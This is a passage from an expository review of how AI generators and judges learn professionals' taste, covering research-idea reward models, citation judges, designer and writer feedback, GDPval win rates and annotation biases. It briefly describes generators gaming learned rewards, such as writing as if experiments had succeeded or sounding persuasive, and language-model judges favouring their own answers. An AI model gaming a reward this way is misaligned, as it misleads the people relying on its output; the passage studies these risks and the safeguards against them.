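The matched model was always the most accurate, but its lead over the other researcher's model was only 1.9 percentage points for the first researcher and 5.3 for the second. The two researchers evidently share most of the taste that these models learned. The test also favoured the matched models, because Gu and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that best predicted its own researcher's ratings on the same 80 requests. This could explain much of the 1.9-point lead. The larger gap to the models trained on language models' scores suggests that a general-purpose language model can't simply replace either researcher, though those reward models also received a literature review that the others did not.

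Gu and colleagues then trained a small generator, Qwen3-8B, against each reward model. They set β to 0, which removed the penalty on distance, and relied on two other safeguards. One was neutral rewriting, in which another language model rewrote each idea in plain language before the reward model scored it. The rewrite removed phrases such as "paradigm-shifting" but kept the scientific content, so the generator couldn't raise its score just by sounding persuasive.

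The other safeguard is to deduct points from the taste score. A language model grades each idea from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each point below 4 lowers the score by 0.25. An invalid format lowers it by 2, and excessive length by up to 2. Suppose an idea has a taste score of 1.2, grades of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4, and 3,000 characters, which is halfway between the length where deductions begin and the length where they reach their maximum. It loses 1 point for quality and 1 for length, so its final reward is −0.8.

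In the final test, each PhD researcher compared 30 ideas from their own generator with ideas GPT-4.1 had written for the same requests. The first researcher preferred the generator's idea in 19 pairs (63.3%) and the second in 17 (56.7%).

These samples are too small to rule out chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would pick the generator's idea at least 19 times in about 10% of such tests, and at least 17 times in about 29%. The approximate 95% ranges for the true preference are 46 to 78% for the first researcher and 39 to 73% for the second, and both include 50%. A researcher would have had to pick the generator's idea at least 21 times to pass the usual 5% test. A combined result of at least 36 out of 60 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If a researcher truly preferred the generator's ideas 60% of the time, a test would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance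 of detecting that preference.

GPT-4.1 was also a weak baseline in 2026. The researchers did not compare the generators with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model and one of the five that wrote the original ideas.

Even a clear win over GPT-4.1 would not show that the generator had learned a personal taste, because the quality deductions could have improved the ideas for any reader. To test for taste, each PhD researcher would have to compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from the other person's, or from one trained on the deductions alone. Gu and colleagues ran both tests only with language models as judges. Terra, Gemini and Haiku chose ideas from their own generator over ideas from another judge's in 63 to 97% of 30 pairs. Terra also chose ideas from its complete generator over ideas from one trained without the taste score in 51 of 76 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. Taste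 may have contributed less for the PhD researchers, because their ratings span only 4 points, compared with 7 for the language models' scores, while the deductions are the same size.

A generator trained without the five quality grades gave the most informative result about overoptimisation. It still had neutral rewriting and the deductions for format and length, but Terra preferred the complete version in 69 of 76 pairs. A model of Terra's taste was therefore not enough to produce the ideas Terra liked best. This doesn't prove that the ideas got worse during training, because Terra did not compare them with ideas from before training. Removing only neutral rewriting mattered less, as Terra preferred the complete version in 45 of 76 pairs, which could be chance.

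The rise in the learned score also predicted success poorly. Haiku's generator gained the most on its reward model's scale (from 3.64 to 4.77), yet Haiku preferred the generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in only 43 of 76 pairs. That share was the lowest among the three language models and within the range expected by chance.

### Learning research taste from citations

Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas, so Tong and colleagues used existing citation counts instead. They paired papers from the same field and period and treated the one with clearly more citations as better. This gave them about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers.

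They first trained a judge, a language model that reads two titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations. The larger version reached 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was about the same (83.1%) on papers from 2025, after the training period. The judge also improved on pairs of papers by the same author, so it hadn't merely learned to recognise famous names or universities.

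A smaller version of the judge then trained a generator that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, the generator writes several ideas and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is its share of wins, so one that beats five of seven rivals gets 0.71. The judge therefore never has to score an idea on its own.

A jury of three language models preferred the larger generator's ideas after training to its ideas before training in 81.5% of cases. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. For seed papers from later in 2025, the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%. Citations therefore account for only part of the improvement. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human researcher judged the ideas and that nobody carried them out. The judge also learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually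 report results, but then had to assess abstracts of work that nobody had done. A generator could exploit this mismatch by writing as if the experiments had succeeded, which Gu and colleagues' deduction for unfaithfulness is meant to discourage.

### Individual taste with the benefit of hindsight

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed only 15 comparisons from each researcher because its program starts from a general model of what makes a proposal promising. A language model scores every proposal on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The program uses the weighted differences between two proposals' scores, along with some conditional rules, to predict which one the researcher will choose.

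The researchers use hindsight to build the general model. They reconstruct what a published project's proposal would have looked like and have one language model, the "student", judge it. Another, the "teacher", is also given evidence of what happened later, such as the results, follow-up work and citations. Where the student is wrong, the teacher revises the written scoring instructions, for instance by adding a rule that might require better evidence for a high novelty score. A filter removes any revision that reveals the outcome, and the researchers keep each remaining revision only if it improves judgements on other proposals. The student is never given the later evidence itself, so the final program can judge proposals whose outcomes are still unknown.

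Fan and colleagues tested the complete program on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, each of whom compared ten further pairs. Their scoring gave more weight to confident choices and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right with the pair in both orders. The program scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best existing method they tried. But the general model scored 0.680 without any personal information. With 70 test pairs, the difference of 0.013 is about one pair, so the 15 comparisons used for personalisation added almost nothing on average. They may have mattered more in particular cases. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the personalised version predicted more of these conflicts than a version that only adjusted the weights.

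The hindsight in this study is also indirect. Language models that had seen the later evidence produced the reference answers, so the student learned to imitate their view of how a project turned out. The program ranks proposals and doesn't train a model to write them. In a separate trial with 20 researchers, when the personal ranking disagreed with a simpler one, people engaged more with the proposals the personal ranking favoured in 68% of untied cases. Engagement ranged from opening a proposal to adopting it, so this shows that the ranking found proposals people wanted to look at, not that those proposals succeeded.

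The three signals measure different things. Gu and colleagues' ratings record what one person likes on reading an idea. Citations count how often later papers refer to a piece of work. That count depends on how many people work on the topic and how useful the paper is to them, and some may cite it to disagree. Fan and colleagues' reference answers record a language model's assessment of a proposal when it is given information about what followed. A company that wants ideas its own scientists will take up has good reason to start with those scientists' ratings. If it wants ideas that work, it still has to carry some of them out. When Si and colleagues had people carry out AI-generated ideas, reviewers' opinions of those ideas fell markedly.

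### Designers' choices, comments, sketches and edits

All these methods reduce a professional's judgement to which item is better, or by how much. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked whether designers could teach a generator more in the same time by giving richer feedback. Twenty-one designers at Apple spent 10.5 minutes each on four tasks, all with screens that a language model had generated. The researchers turned all the feedback into pairs of a better and a worse screen. Six members of the research team then picked the screen they preferred in a sample of the pairs, without knowing which was supposed to be better.

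| Task | Examples collected | Source of the "better" screen | Agreement with the research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two screens | 1,063 | the designer's choice | 49.2% |
| Write comments on a screen | 152 | a language model that followed the comments | 57.3% |
| Mark areas of a screen and comment on them | 181 | a language model that followed the marks and comments | 63.6% |
| Edit the screen in design software | 64 | the designer's edit | 76.1% |

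The team then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to train a generator. The same six people compared the resulting screens without knowing which generator had made them. The generator trained on sketches (the marked areas with comments) did best, and the one trained on edits also improved on the original. Those trained on comments and choices did no better than the original or slightly worse. Sketches may have beaten edits because there were nearly three times as many sketches. A newer open model trained on the sketches also beat GPT-5 in the same kind of test. The sketches had taken the designers less than four hours in total.

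This is a notable result against bare choices, but the agreement figures make the difference look larger than it is. The designers who made choices saw only screens that a program had already selected as the best, so many pairs were close in quality. Edited screens had been deliberately changed to improve them, so most people would probably prefer them to the originals. Agreement was higher partly because those pairs were easier to judge. The 49.2% may also mean that the designers valued something that the six researchers did not. The designers in DesignPref agreed with each other on 62.4% of pairs, so preferences between AI-generated screens are not always random.

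The final comparison has the same weakness. The research team judged by its own taste whether a generator had improved, and the kinds of feedback that agreed best with that taste produced the best generators. The team also made only about 27 comparisons between any two generators, too few to separate two that are nearly equal. A test with designers from outside the team would show more reliably whether a generator learns from sketches what designers want.

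### Professional writers' edits

Edits have been more convincing for prose, where professionals outside the research team judged the results. The edits come from *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, for which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to correct paragraphs written by language models. The writers agreed on typical faults, which the researchers sorted into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition.

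In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers trained a reward model on 1,282 pairs of paragraphs from before and after editing. They counted the edited version as better and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The model picked the better text in 74.3% of cases, averaged over five sets of comparisons, but its accuracy varied widely between sets. It was right in 99.8% of pairs in a set that contrasted human with AI writing. A commercial AI detector did equally well on that set, so the model may partly have learned to recognise AI text. It scored 67.3% on pairs of two human texts and 51.0% on votes by ordinary users.

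The researchers used the edits to train the reward model and to train two language models to imitate the editing process of marking a weak passage, rewriting it and putting the new version into the text. For each of 100 drafts, a language model produced 20 edited versions. The researchers dropped any that scored below the draft, then took the highest-scoring version and a random one from the rest. Nine professional writers ranked these two versions and the original draft. The researchers did not further train the model that produced the edited versions.

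The highest-scoring versions had an average rank of 1.58, the random ones 2.09 and the drafts 2.26, where a random order would give 2 for each. The random edits were only slightly better than the drafts, so most of the benefit came from selecting with the reward model. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores differed by at most half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

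There was no sign of overoptimisation, but picking the best of 20 optimises only weakly against a score. Training for thousands of steps against the same reward model could still produce texts that score well but read badly. Selection is therefore a safer first use of a learned score than training, for a team that can generate several outputs for each request. It doesn't always help, though. Gu and colleagues also had the untrained generator write eight ideas and used Terra's reward model to pick one. Terra preferred the trained generator's ideas to these picks in 60 of 76 pairs, the same rate as when the untrained generator wrote a single idea.

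Correcting faults also teaches little about excellence, because a dull paragraph may still be dull after an editor removes its clichés. To compare language models with award-winning authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues first had to add human texts to the training data, including 100 paragraphs by such authors, which they gave the top score of 10.

### Whether to collect a bare choice

When people choose between outputs without editing them, their feedback is limited to what the generator already produces. If both screens hide the total price, choosing one doesn't train the generator to show it, whereas a designer who edits either screen can put the price where it belongs. Chakrabarty and colleagues raise a similar objection to making people choose between two poor texts when they can't reject both, the "plague vs. cholera" problem at Novartis. An edit also records where the fault is. When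 the feedback is only a choice between two whole screens, the reward model needs many examples to learn which differences mattered.

But edits are slow, taking 3.45 minutes each in the Apple study, compared with about 12 seconds for a choice. Each edited item is paired with its original, so a reward model can learn to recognise signs of editing instead of quality. This risk is greater when a language model carries out a designer's comments, because the preferred screen then always has that model's typical features, and the designer never confirmed that it was better. Pukdee and colleagues pointed out that pairs made by editing can also violate the Bradley–Terry model. And some professionals can't easily make the better version themselves. A chemist can draw a changed molecule in seconds but may not know how to fix what she dislikes, and a researcher can reject an idea without having a better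 one.

Choices are therefore most useful when professionals can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it, and when the generator already produces some good work. Edits are more useful when most outputs share faults that a professional can quickly correct. A designer could also do both, by choosing the better of two screens and then spending a minute improving it. This would rank three screens, with the edited one first, but none of these studies tried it.

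A team can answer this question for its own field much as Wu and colleagues did, by having professionals spend the same number of hours on each kind of feedback and comparing the resulting generators. The judges should be professionals who did not supply the training data. Some pairs should compare each generator's work with work from its earlier versions, so the team can see when further training stops helping.

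## Can professionals' comparisons measure how good AI systems are?

A generator can keep beating its earlier versions and still produce worse work than a competent person. To compare it with people, a team can show professionals the generator's work beside another professional's and ask which they prefer, without saying which is which. The team usually reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the professionals prefer the generator's work.

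### How GDPval works

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a comparison for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance and frequency.

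Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file that a professional produced. The researchers compared models on 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. These 220 tasks take a professional about seven hours each on average.

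Each judge worked in the occupation the task came from. Judges saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings in detail. A comparison took them more than an hour on average, whereas the chemist who guided CheapVS needed about 16 seconds. Every model attempted each task three times and three judges graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

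The judges could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI system. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content.

GDPval also left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, so we can learn little from it about the work that professionals find hardest to explain. Unarticulated judgement could still affect the grading, because the judges often considered style, structure and relevance as well as correctness. Having to write reasons may have led the judges to favour criteria that are easy to state, as it seems to have done with the students who tasted jam.

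### Wins, ties and the results of 2026

Judges can also call a comparison a tie. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the public GDPval leaderboard shows both wins alone and wins plus ties. These two figures can differ a lot. Suppose one model wins 50 of 100 comparisons and loses 50, while another wins 20, loses 20 and ties 60. Neither is better than the professionals overall, but the first wins or ties 50% of the time and the second 80%.

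The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reported much higher rates.

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If these figures also come from 220 tasks, each could have a margin of error of up to about five percentage points. In that case, Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly behind, but the order of the other five is uncertain. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the table no longer covers its strongest models.

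An overall win rate also averages over very different kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text and 48% on slides. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than tasks in other formats, so format may not explain the difference. Still, presentation seems to matter, because GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when they gave it general instructions, mostly about checking its files for formatting errors.

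### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate doesn't show how large the wins and losses were. To find out how bad GPT-5's losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals rate deliverables of its that had lost to the human version. They rated about 3% catastrophic, with failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insulted customer, and about 26% bad and unfit for use. They rated roughly half acceptable but weaker than the human version, and judged GPT-5's version better in the remaining 23%.

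These ratings suggest that a model can have a low win rate even when most of its work is usable. In the researchers' cost analysis, GPT-5 has a win rate of 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit and the other 82% were usable, assuming that everything that won or tied was usable. A manager who needs a passable first draft would care more about the share of usable work than about the win rate.

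A hospital or a bank would care more about the catastrophic cases, which make up nearly 2% of all deliverables. The true share may be higher, because nobody rechecked the deliverables that won. A judge who misses a dangerous mistake in a polished report may well record a win.

Even rare mistakes of this kind can cancel the savings from using a model. In the cost analysis, a professional's own work costs $361 per task on average, and reviewing a model's work costs $86. If she tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever its version is worse, the average cost is about $307, which saves $54 per task. But if one serious error in every hundred tasks gets past her review and costs more than $5,400 to fix, the savings are gone. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

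A win also doesn't show that the winning item was good, as when the Novartis chemists compared two bad molecules. Judges could say separately whether each deliverable is fit to send to a client and whether any mistake in it could do serious harm. After an hour with the files, they would need very little extra time to answer these two questions.

The requests were unusually clear. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. People often have to find out what the task is, so a high win rate on complete instructions probably overstates how well a model would do in an ordinary office.

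### An automated judge for GDPval

Professionals take more than an hour per comparison, so testing every new model with them is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore built an automated judge from GPT-5. They scored each verdict 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie. They measured the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. The automated judge agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

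The automated judge agreed with people less often about the stronger OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that language models often favour their own answers. The judge also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. The researchers still recommend using human judges.

For a benchmark, the direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose professionals prefer model A's work to a human's in 60% of comparisons and model B's in 50%. A careless judge that reverses a random fifth of the verdicts would give A 56% and B 50%, so A would still lead. A biased judge might get every verdict on A right but wrongly count a fifth of B's comparisons as wins. It would put B ahead by 70% to 60%, even though it would agree with the professionals more often than the careless judge would (90% of verdicts, compared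 with 80%).

### Nine criteria for AI-generated designs

GDPval's judges often rejected a deliverable for a fault that others could check, such as a missing file or an instruction the model had not followed. Automated judges have more trouble when professionals choose between competent images. In *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues asked ten professional graphic designers to compare posters, logos, social media posts and similar designs made by four image generators. Five designers judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other five judged overall preference and how well the image followed the written description in its colours, layout and text. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. For every prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of the four images, and the researchers turned the six choices into a ranking.

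Before training anything, they tested whether the designers agreed more than random rankings would. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two designers who agree on four of the six pairs have a τ of (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, while random rankings average 0. The designers' average τ ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested text appeared correctly, so two designers agreed on about 55 to 61% of pairs. Agreement this far above 50% would almost never arise by chance across 80 prompts, but it is weak. It is similar to the agreement between people who rank sushi (0.14) or films (0.22), and lower than in a dataset of choices between general AI-generated images (0.30).

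Zhu and colleagues also counted majority cycles among the five designers. Random rankings would produce at least one cycle in about 21% of prompts. The reported rates range from 6% to 15%. In total, about 84 of the 720 prompts had a cycle, compared with about 152 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common taste, with individual noise, and do not split into factions.

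The cycle count doesn't rule out factions, because two factions can never produce a cycle. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A, every majority follows the first three. This split would give an average τ of −0.2, which the data exclude. But designers who all dislike garbled text and split into two camps over colour could produce both a low positive τ and few cycles. One designer in each group disagreed with the others on most criteria, and without repeated pairs we can't tell whether these designers were careless or had different tastes.

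The researchers then tested nine existing AI models against the majority choice of the five designers. Three were scorers trained on image preferences or ratings, and six were general models that take both text and images as input. Guessing would match the majority 50% of the time. The best model, a scorer called HPSv2.1 that was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons, matched it 54.3% of the time, and the worst 49.9%.

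The six general models often chose an image based on its position. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models still picked the same side in 44 to 87% of pairs. The researchers counted each of these pairs as half right. The largest Qwen model picked the same side in 46% of pairs and agreed with the designers on 57% of the rest, for an overall score of about 54%. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

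### What another designer would score

A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. They conclude that it is about 13 points short of the 74.1% ceiling, which is how often a single designer matches the majority. But that majority includes the designer's own vote, so the table instead compares each designer with the other four and counts a 2–2 split as half right.

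| Votes of the five designers | Share of pairs | A designer matches the majority of all five | A designer matches the majority of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74% | 60% |

The difference comes from the close votes. In a 3–2 vote, the other four people split 2–2 for each of the three winners, which counts as half a match, and 3–1 against each of the two losers, which counts as zero, so the average is 30%. Coin tosses would match the majority of the other four only 50% of the time, compared with 69% for the majority of all five, so the 60% is much easier to interpret.

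The trained model's 61.1% is therefore about what another designer would achieve. The comparison is approximate, because the model had to match five votes and the designer four. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several versions and reported the one that scored best on the same test pairs. No judge could do much better than 74% at predicting individual designers' choices on these pairs, because the majority's favourite matches only 74% of those choices. Neither an automated judge nor a designer could therefore agree with designers 90% of the time.

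An equal average doesn't make the model a substitute for a designer. When four designers all preferred the same image, the fifth agreed with them 71% of the time. When the four split 3–1, the fifth sided with the three 61% of the time. The model was right on 65% of the unanimous pairs and 60% of the 3–2 pairs, so it was only slightly better on the clear cases. A team that tests an automated judge should report its agreement separately for unanimous and split pairs, and compare it with the agreement of a professional whose own vote is left out of the majority.

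### Scientific hypotheses and molecules

General-purpose judges did no better with scientists. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the background and open question of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They invited the papers' authors to rate five hypotheses each on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them, and 6,749 scientists took part.

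To test automated judges, the researchers turned the ratings into pairs in which the same scientist had rated one hypothesis higher than the other, and set aside 5,000 pairs. Of three leading reward models from a public ranking, the best picked the scientist's choice in 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability and 49% for novelty. A language model that searched the web before judging scored 41% for feasibility, 55% for probability and 43% for novelty. Its two scores below 50% may be due to ties rather than a preference for the hypotheses scientists rated lower, since it gave many hypotheses almost the same middling score and a tie probably counted as a wrong answer.

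A model trained on the scientists' own ratings did clearly better, at 62 to 69% in biology and 62 to 67% in social science. Bao and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 61% agreement they calculated between reviewers of conference papers. But those reviewers judged complete papers, and their agreement also depends on how much two people's standards differ. Each scientist rated hypotheses derived from their own paper, so the study can't show how often a second scientist would have agreed, or whether the model predicts these ratings better than a colleague would.

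The authors were also more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated them as less novel. An automated judge trained to imitate scientists' willingness to adopt ideas would probably learn this preference too, and a benchmark that used it would reward AI systems for proposing ideas similar to those scientists already have.

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which introduced the ChemBench benchmark, found a similar result with the Novartis choices. Language models often did no better than random guessing at matching the chemists' choices, although the same models did well on many chemistry questions with a known answer. Disagreement among the chemists can't fully explain this, since MolSkill predicted their choices well above chance. The models were from around 2024, and newer ones may have improved.

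In all three fields, a fairly small model that had learned from the professionals did better than general judges that had not. Before using an off-the-shelf judge to compare AI systems, a team should collect a few hundred choices from its own professionals and check whether the judge predicts those choices better than chance.

### School essays

Programs that score school writing have been in use for much longer and have done better. *Contrasting State-of-the-Art Automated Scoring of Essays* (Shermis and Hamner, 2012) tested nine of them on essays from American schools and found that their scores were broadly similar to those of human markers. These programs had learned from marked essays on the same topics, which probably helped for the same reason as in the other fields.

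A program whose average scores are similar to those of human markers can still be unfair to particular groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali reported in 2012 that a program used for admissions tests gave essays by test takers from mainland China higher scores than human markers did. If the group is small, such a difference would barely affect overall agreement. These programs marked essays instead of comparing pairs, and they predate today's language models, so the results show which errors to look for but not how large those errors are now.

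A stricter test would check both the AI judge and the teachers against a separate measure, instead of treating the teachers' verdicts as the truth. For the GCSE essays that Benton and Gallacher studied, researchers already have marks, comparisons and the pupils' results in related work. An AI judge could compare the same pairs, and researchers could check whether its scores correlate with those results as strongly as the teachers' scores do. If so, the AI's disagreement with any one teacher would matter much less.

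### When professionals can no longer tell

As AI systems improve, professionals may find the systems' work harder to check or to distinguish from human work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that judges agreed most about the weakest models. Their explanation is that weak work is easy to tell from a professional's.

Some of the fall in agreement comes from the change in win rate alone. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. Two judges who each let it win in a random 12.5% of comparisons would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually choose the professional. Such random judges would agree half the time at a win rate of 50%, and about 74% of the time at 85%. A fall or rise in agreement therefore doesn't prove that professionals have become worse or better at judging. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and showing judges the same deliverables twice would also help.

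When most comparisons favour the AI system, the professional's work becomes less useful as a standard. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing it with work from increasingly strong models. The win rate then still shows which system is better, but it no longer shows how either compares with people.

Long tasks are also a problem because their deliverables take so long to review. Reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes on average, about 27% of the time a professional needs to do the task. The longest of the 220 tasks takes about 100 hours, so at the same rate one review would take about 27 hours. A judge who stops after two hours can assess the layout and spot-check a few numbers, but may miss an error in a formula that everything else depends on.

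In some fields, AI systems already predict outcomes better than the professionals who would judge them. In Luo and colleagues' test, for example, language models made better predictions than neuroscientists. If two models made different predictions, a neuroscientist asked to choose the better one would often be wrong, so it would be better to check the predictions against the result of the experiment.

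When no later outcome will show which work was better, AI assistance can sometimes help people judge work they can't check alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two language models argued for different answers and could quote the story. People who read these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But each question had a correct answthat a quotation could support, and a choice between two page layouts or business plans rarely does.

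A team can measure how much its judges miss by planting errors. It could take 50 short and 50 long reports that several professionals have checked thoroughly, insert one serious mistake into half of each group, and mix the reports in with the ordinary comparisons. If judges find 20 of the 25 mistakes in short reports but only 8 of the 25 in long ones, the win rates for long reports mostly reflect what judges can see at a glance. The team could then give judges more time, or have them check parts of a report instead of choosing between two complete ones.

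## What besides professional judgement gets into the data?

A judge who picks the better-looking of two reports because she has no time to check either leaves the same record as one who has read both carefully. A model fitted to these records will learn anything that influences the choices often enough, whether or not it has to do with professional judgement. Researchers can introduce unrelated influences by how they design the screen, word the question or select the pairs. Others come from the items or from the judges' working conditions. A team can detect many of these influences with little extra work if it plans the checks before collecting the data.

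### The side of the screen

A judge who can't decide may click the side she usually clicks. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) distinguishes careless judges, who always choose the same side, from judges who default to one side only when they are confused or tired.

The damage from favouring one side depends on whether the software shuffles the sides. Suppose a designer clicks on the left screen in a fifth of all pairs, whatever it shows, and judges the rest properly. If two generators are equally good but one generator's screens are always on the left, that generator wins 60% of the comparisons. With shuffled sides it wins 50%. Some noise remains even with shuffling, so a generator that deserves to win 80% of the time would win only 74%.

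In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), judges compared pairs of chatbot answers and preferred the second in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This could reflect a habit of favouring the second position, or stronger language models may have written more of the second answers. The judges' separate helpfulness ratings favoured the second answer by a similar margin, but they gave those ratings with both answers in front of them, so the same habit could have affected the ratings too.

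*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset, used specialists for some subjects, such as people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code. The average preference was 0.02 for science and −0.13 for code, on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better). Both averages are close to zero, but they would also be if half the judges favoured whichever answer came first and half favoured whichever came second.

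It is therefore better to check each judge separately. Over 200 shuffled pairs, someone without a side habit will usually choose the left item between 43 and 57% of the time. The 2016 paper goes further and estimates a number γ for each judge, which is positive if the judge favours the left. In the Bradley–Terry model, this would give

P(left item chosen) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>left</sub> − *s*<sub>right</sub> + γ)</sup>)

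When two items have equal scores, a habit of favouring the left side with a γ of 0.5 raises the left item's chance of winning from 50% to 62%. When the left item's score is higher by 2, the same habit raises its chance only from 88% to 92%. Side habits therefore most distort the results for close pairs, which adaptive software tends to select.

Another check is to repeat pairs with the sides swapped. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not try this with its human judges because they might remember the sentences or their earlier answers. Waiting a week and mixing the repeats with new pairs would probably reduce the problem, but a professional may well remember a striking molecule for longer.

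### Seeing two items together

Putting two items side by side can change which one people prefer. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer in a language called KY. Some saw both candidates and others saw only one, and all said what salary they would pay. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average amounts.

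| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| B | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |

Students who saw both candidates offered B $2,000 more than A. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw A offered $5,900 more than those who saw B. The $2,000 difference alone could be due to chance, but the change between the two conditions is very unlikely to be.

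Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but few had any idea whether 70 programs was a lot. When they saw one candidate, they relied mainly on the grade. Next to a candidate with 10 programs, 70 looked impressive, so experience counted for more.

The same thing could happen with two app screens. A designer who sees them side by side may notice that one offers more functions and prefer it for that reason, whereas a user who sees only that screen may find it crowded. Professionals are probably less susceptible to this when they know what counts as a high or low value. This would fit the eye specialists' results, where ranking photographs by separate grades gave nearly the same order as comparing them.

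A team can check whether comparing items side by side changes their ranking by asking a second group to score each item alone. If the two rankings differ, the check doesn't show which is right, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that experiments comparing the two ways of judging leave open whether either is reliable. It seems sensible to choose the one that more closely resembles how people will use the work. Comparison suits chemists, who have to choose between candidate molecules, but separate scoring may suit stories better because a reader usually sees only one version.

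### A third item

In the example with the five chemists, adding a weak candidate changed the winner although nobody changed their mind. A third item can also change people's minds. Suppose a chemist is undecided between molecule A, which is more potent, and molecule B, which is easier to make. If she also sees C, which is as potent as B but harder to make, B may seem like the sensible choice because it is clearly better than C.

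*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the kind of reversal Hsee had found. The effect may be small in professional work. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), judges scored several translations on one screen, and a translation lost 0.5 points on average when a stronger system's translation was also shown. For comparison, the average scores of the human translations ranged from about 75 to 81.

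Showing only two items at a time avoids this problem within a screen, but judges may still remember the previous pair. When a study shows more items together, as TIGER did with five research ideas, researchers can group the items at random so that no item always appears beside strong ones. They can measure the effect by showing some pairs both with and without a third item.

### What the question leaves open

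The vague question at Novartis let chemists use criteria they could not name, but it also let one chemist judge how easy a molecule would be to make while another judged how safe it looked. They might then disagree on a pair even if they would have agreed on both criteria.

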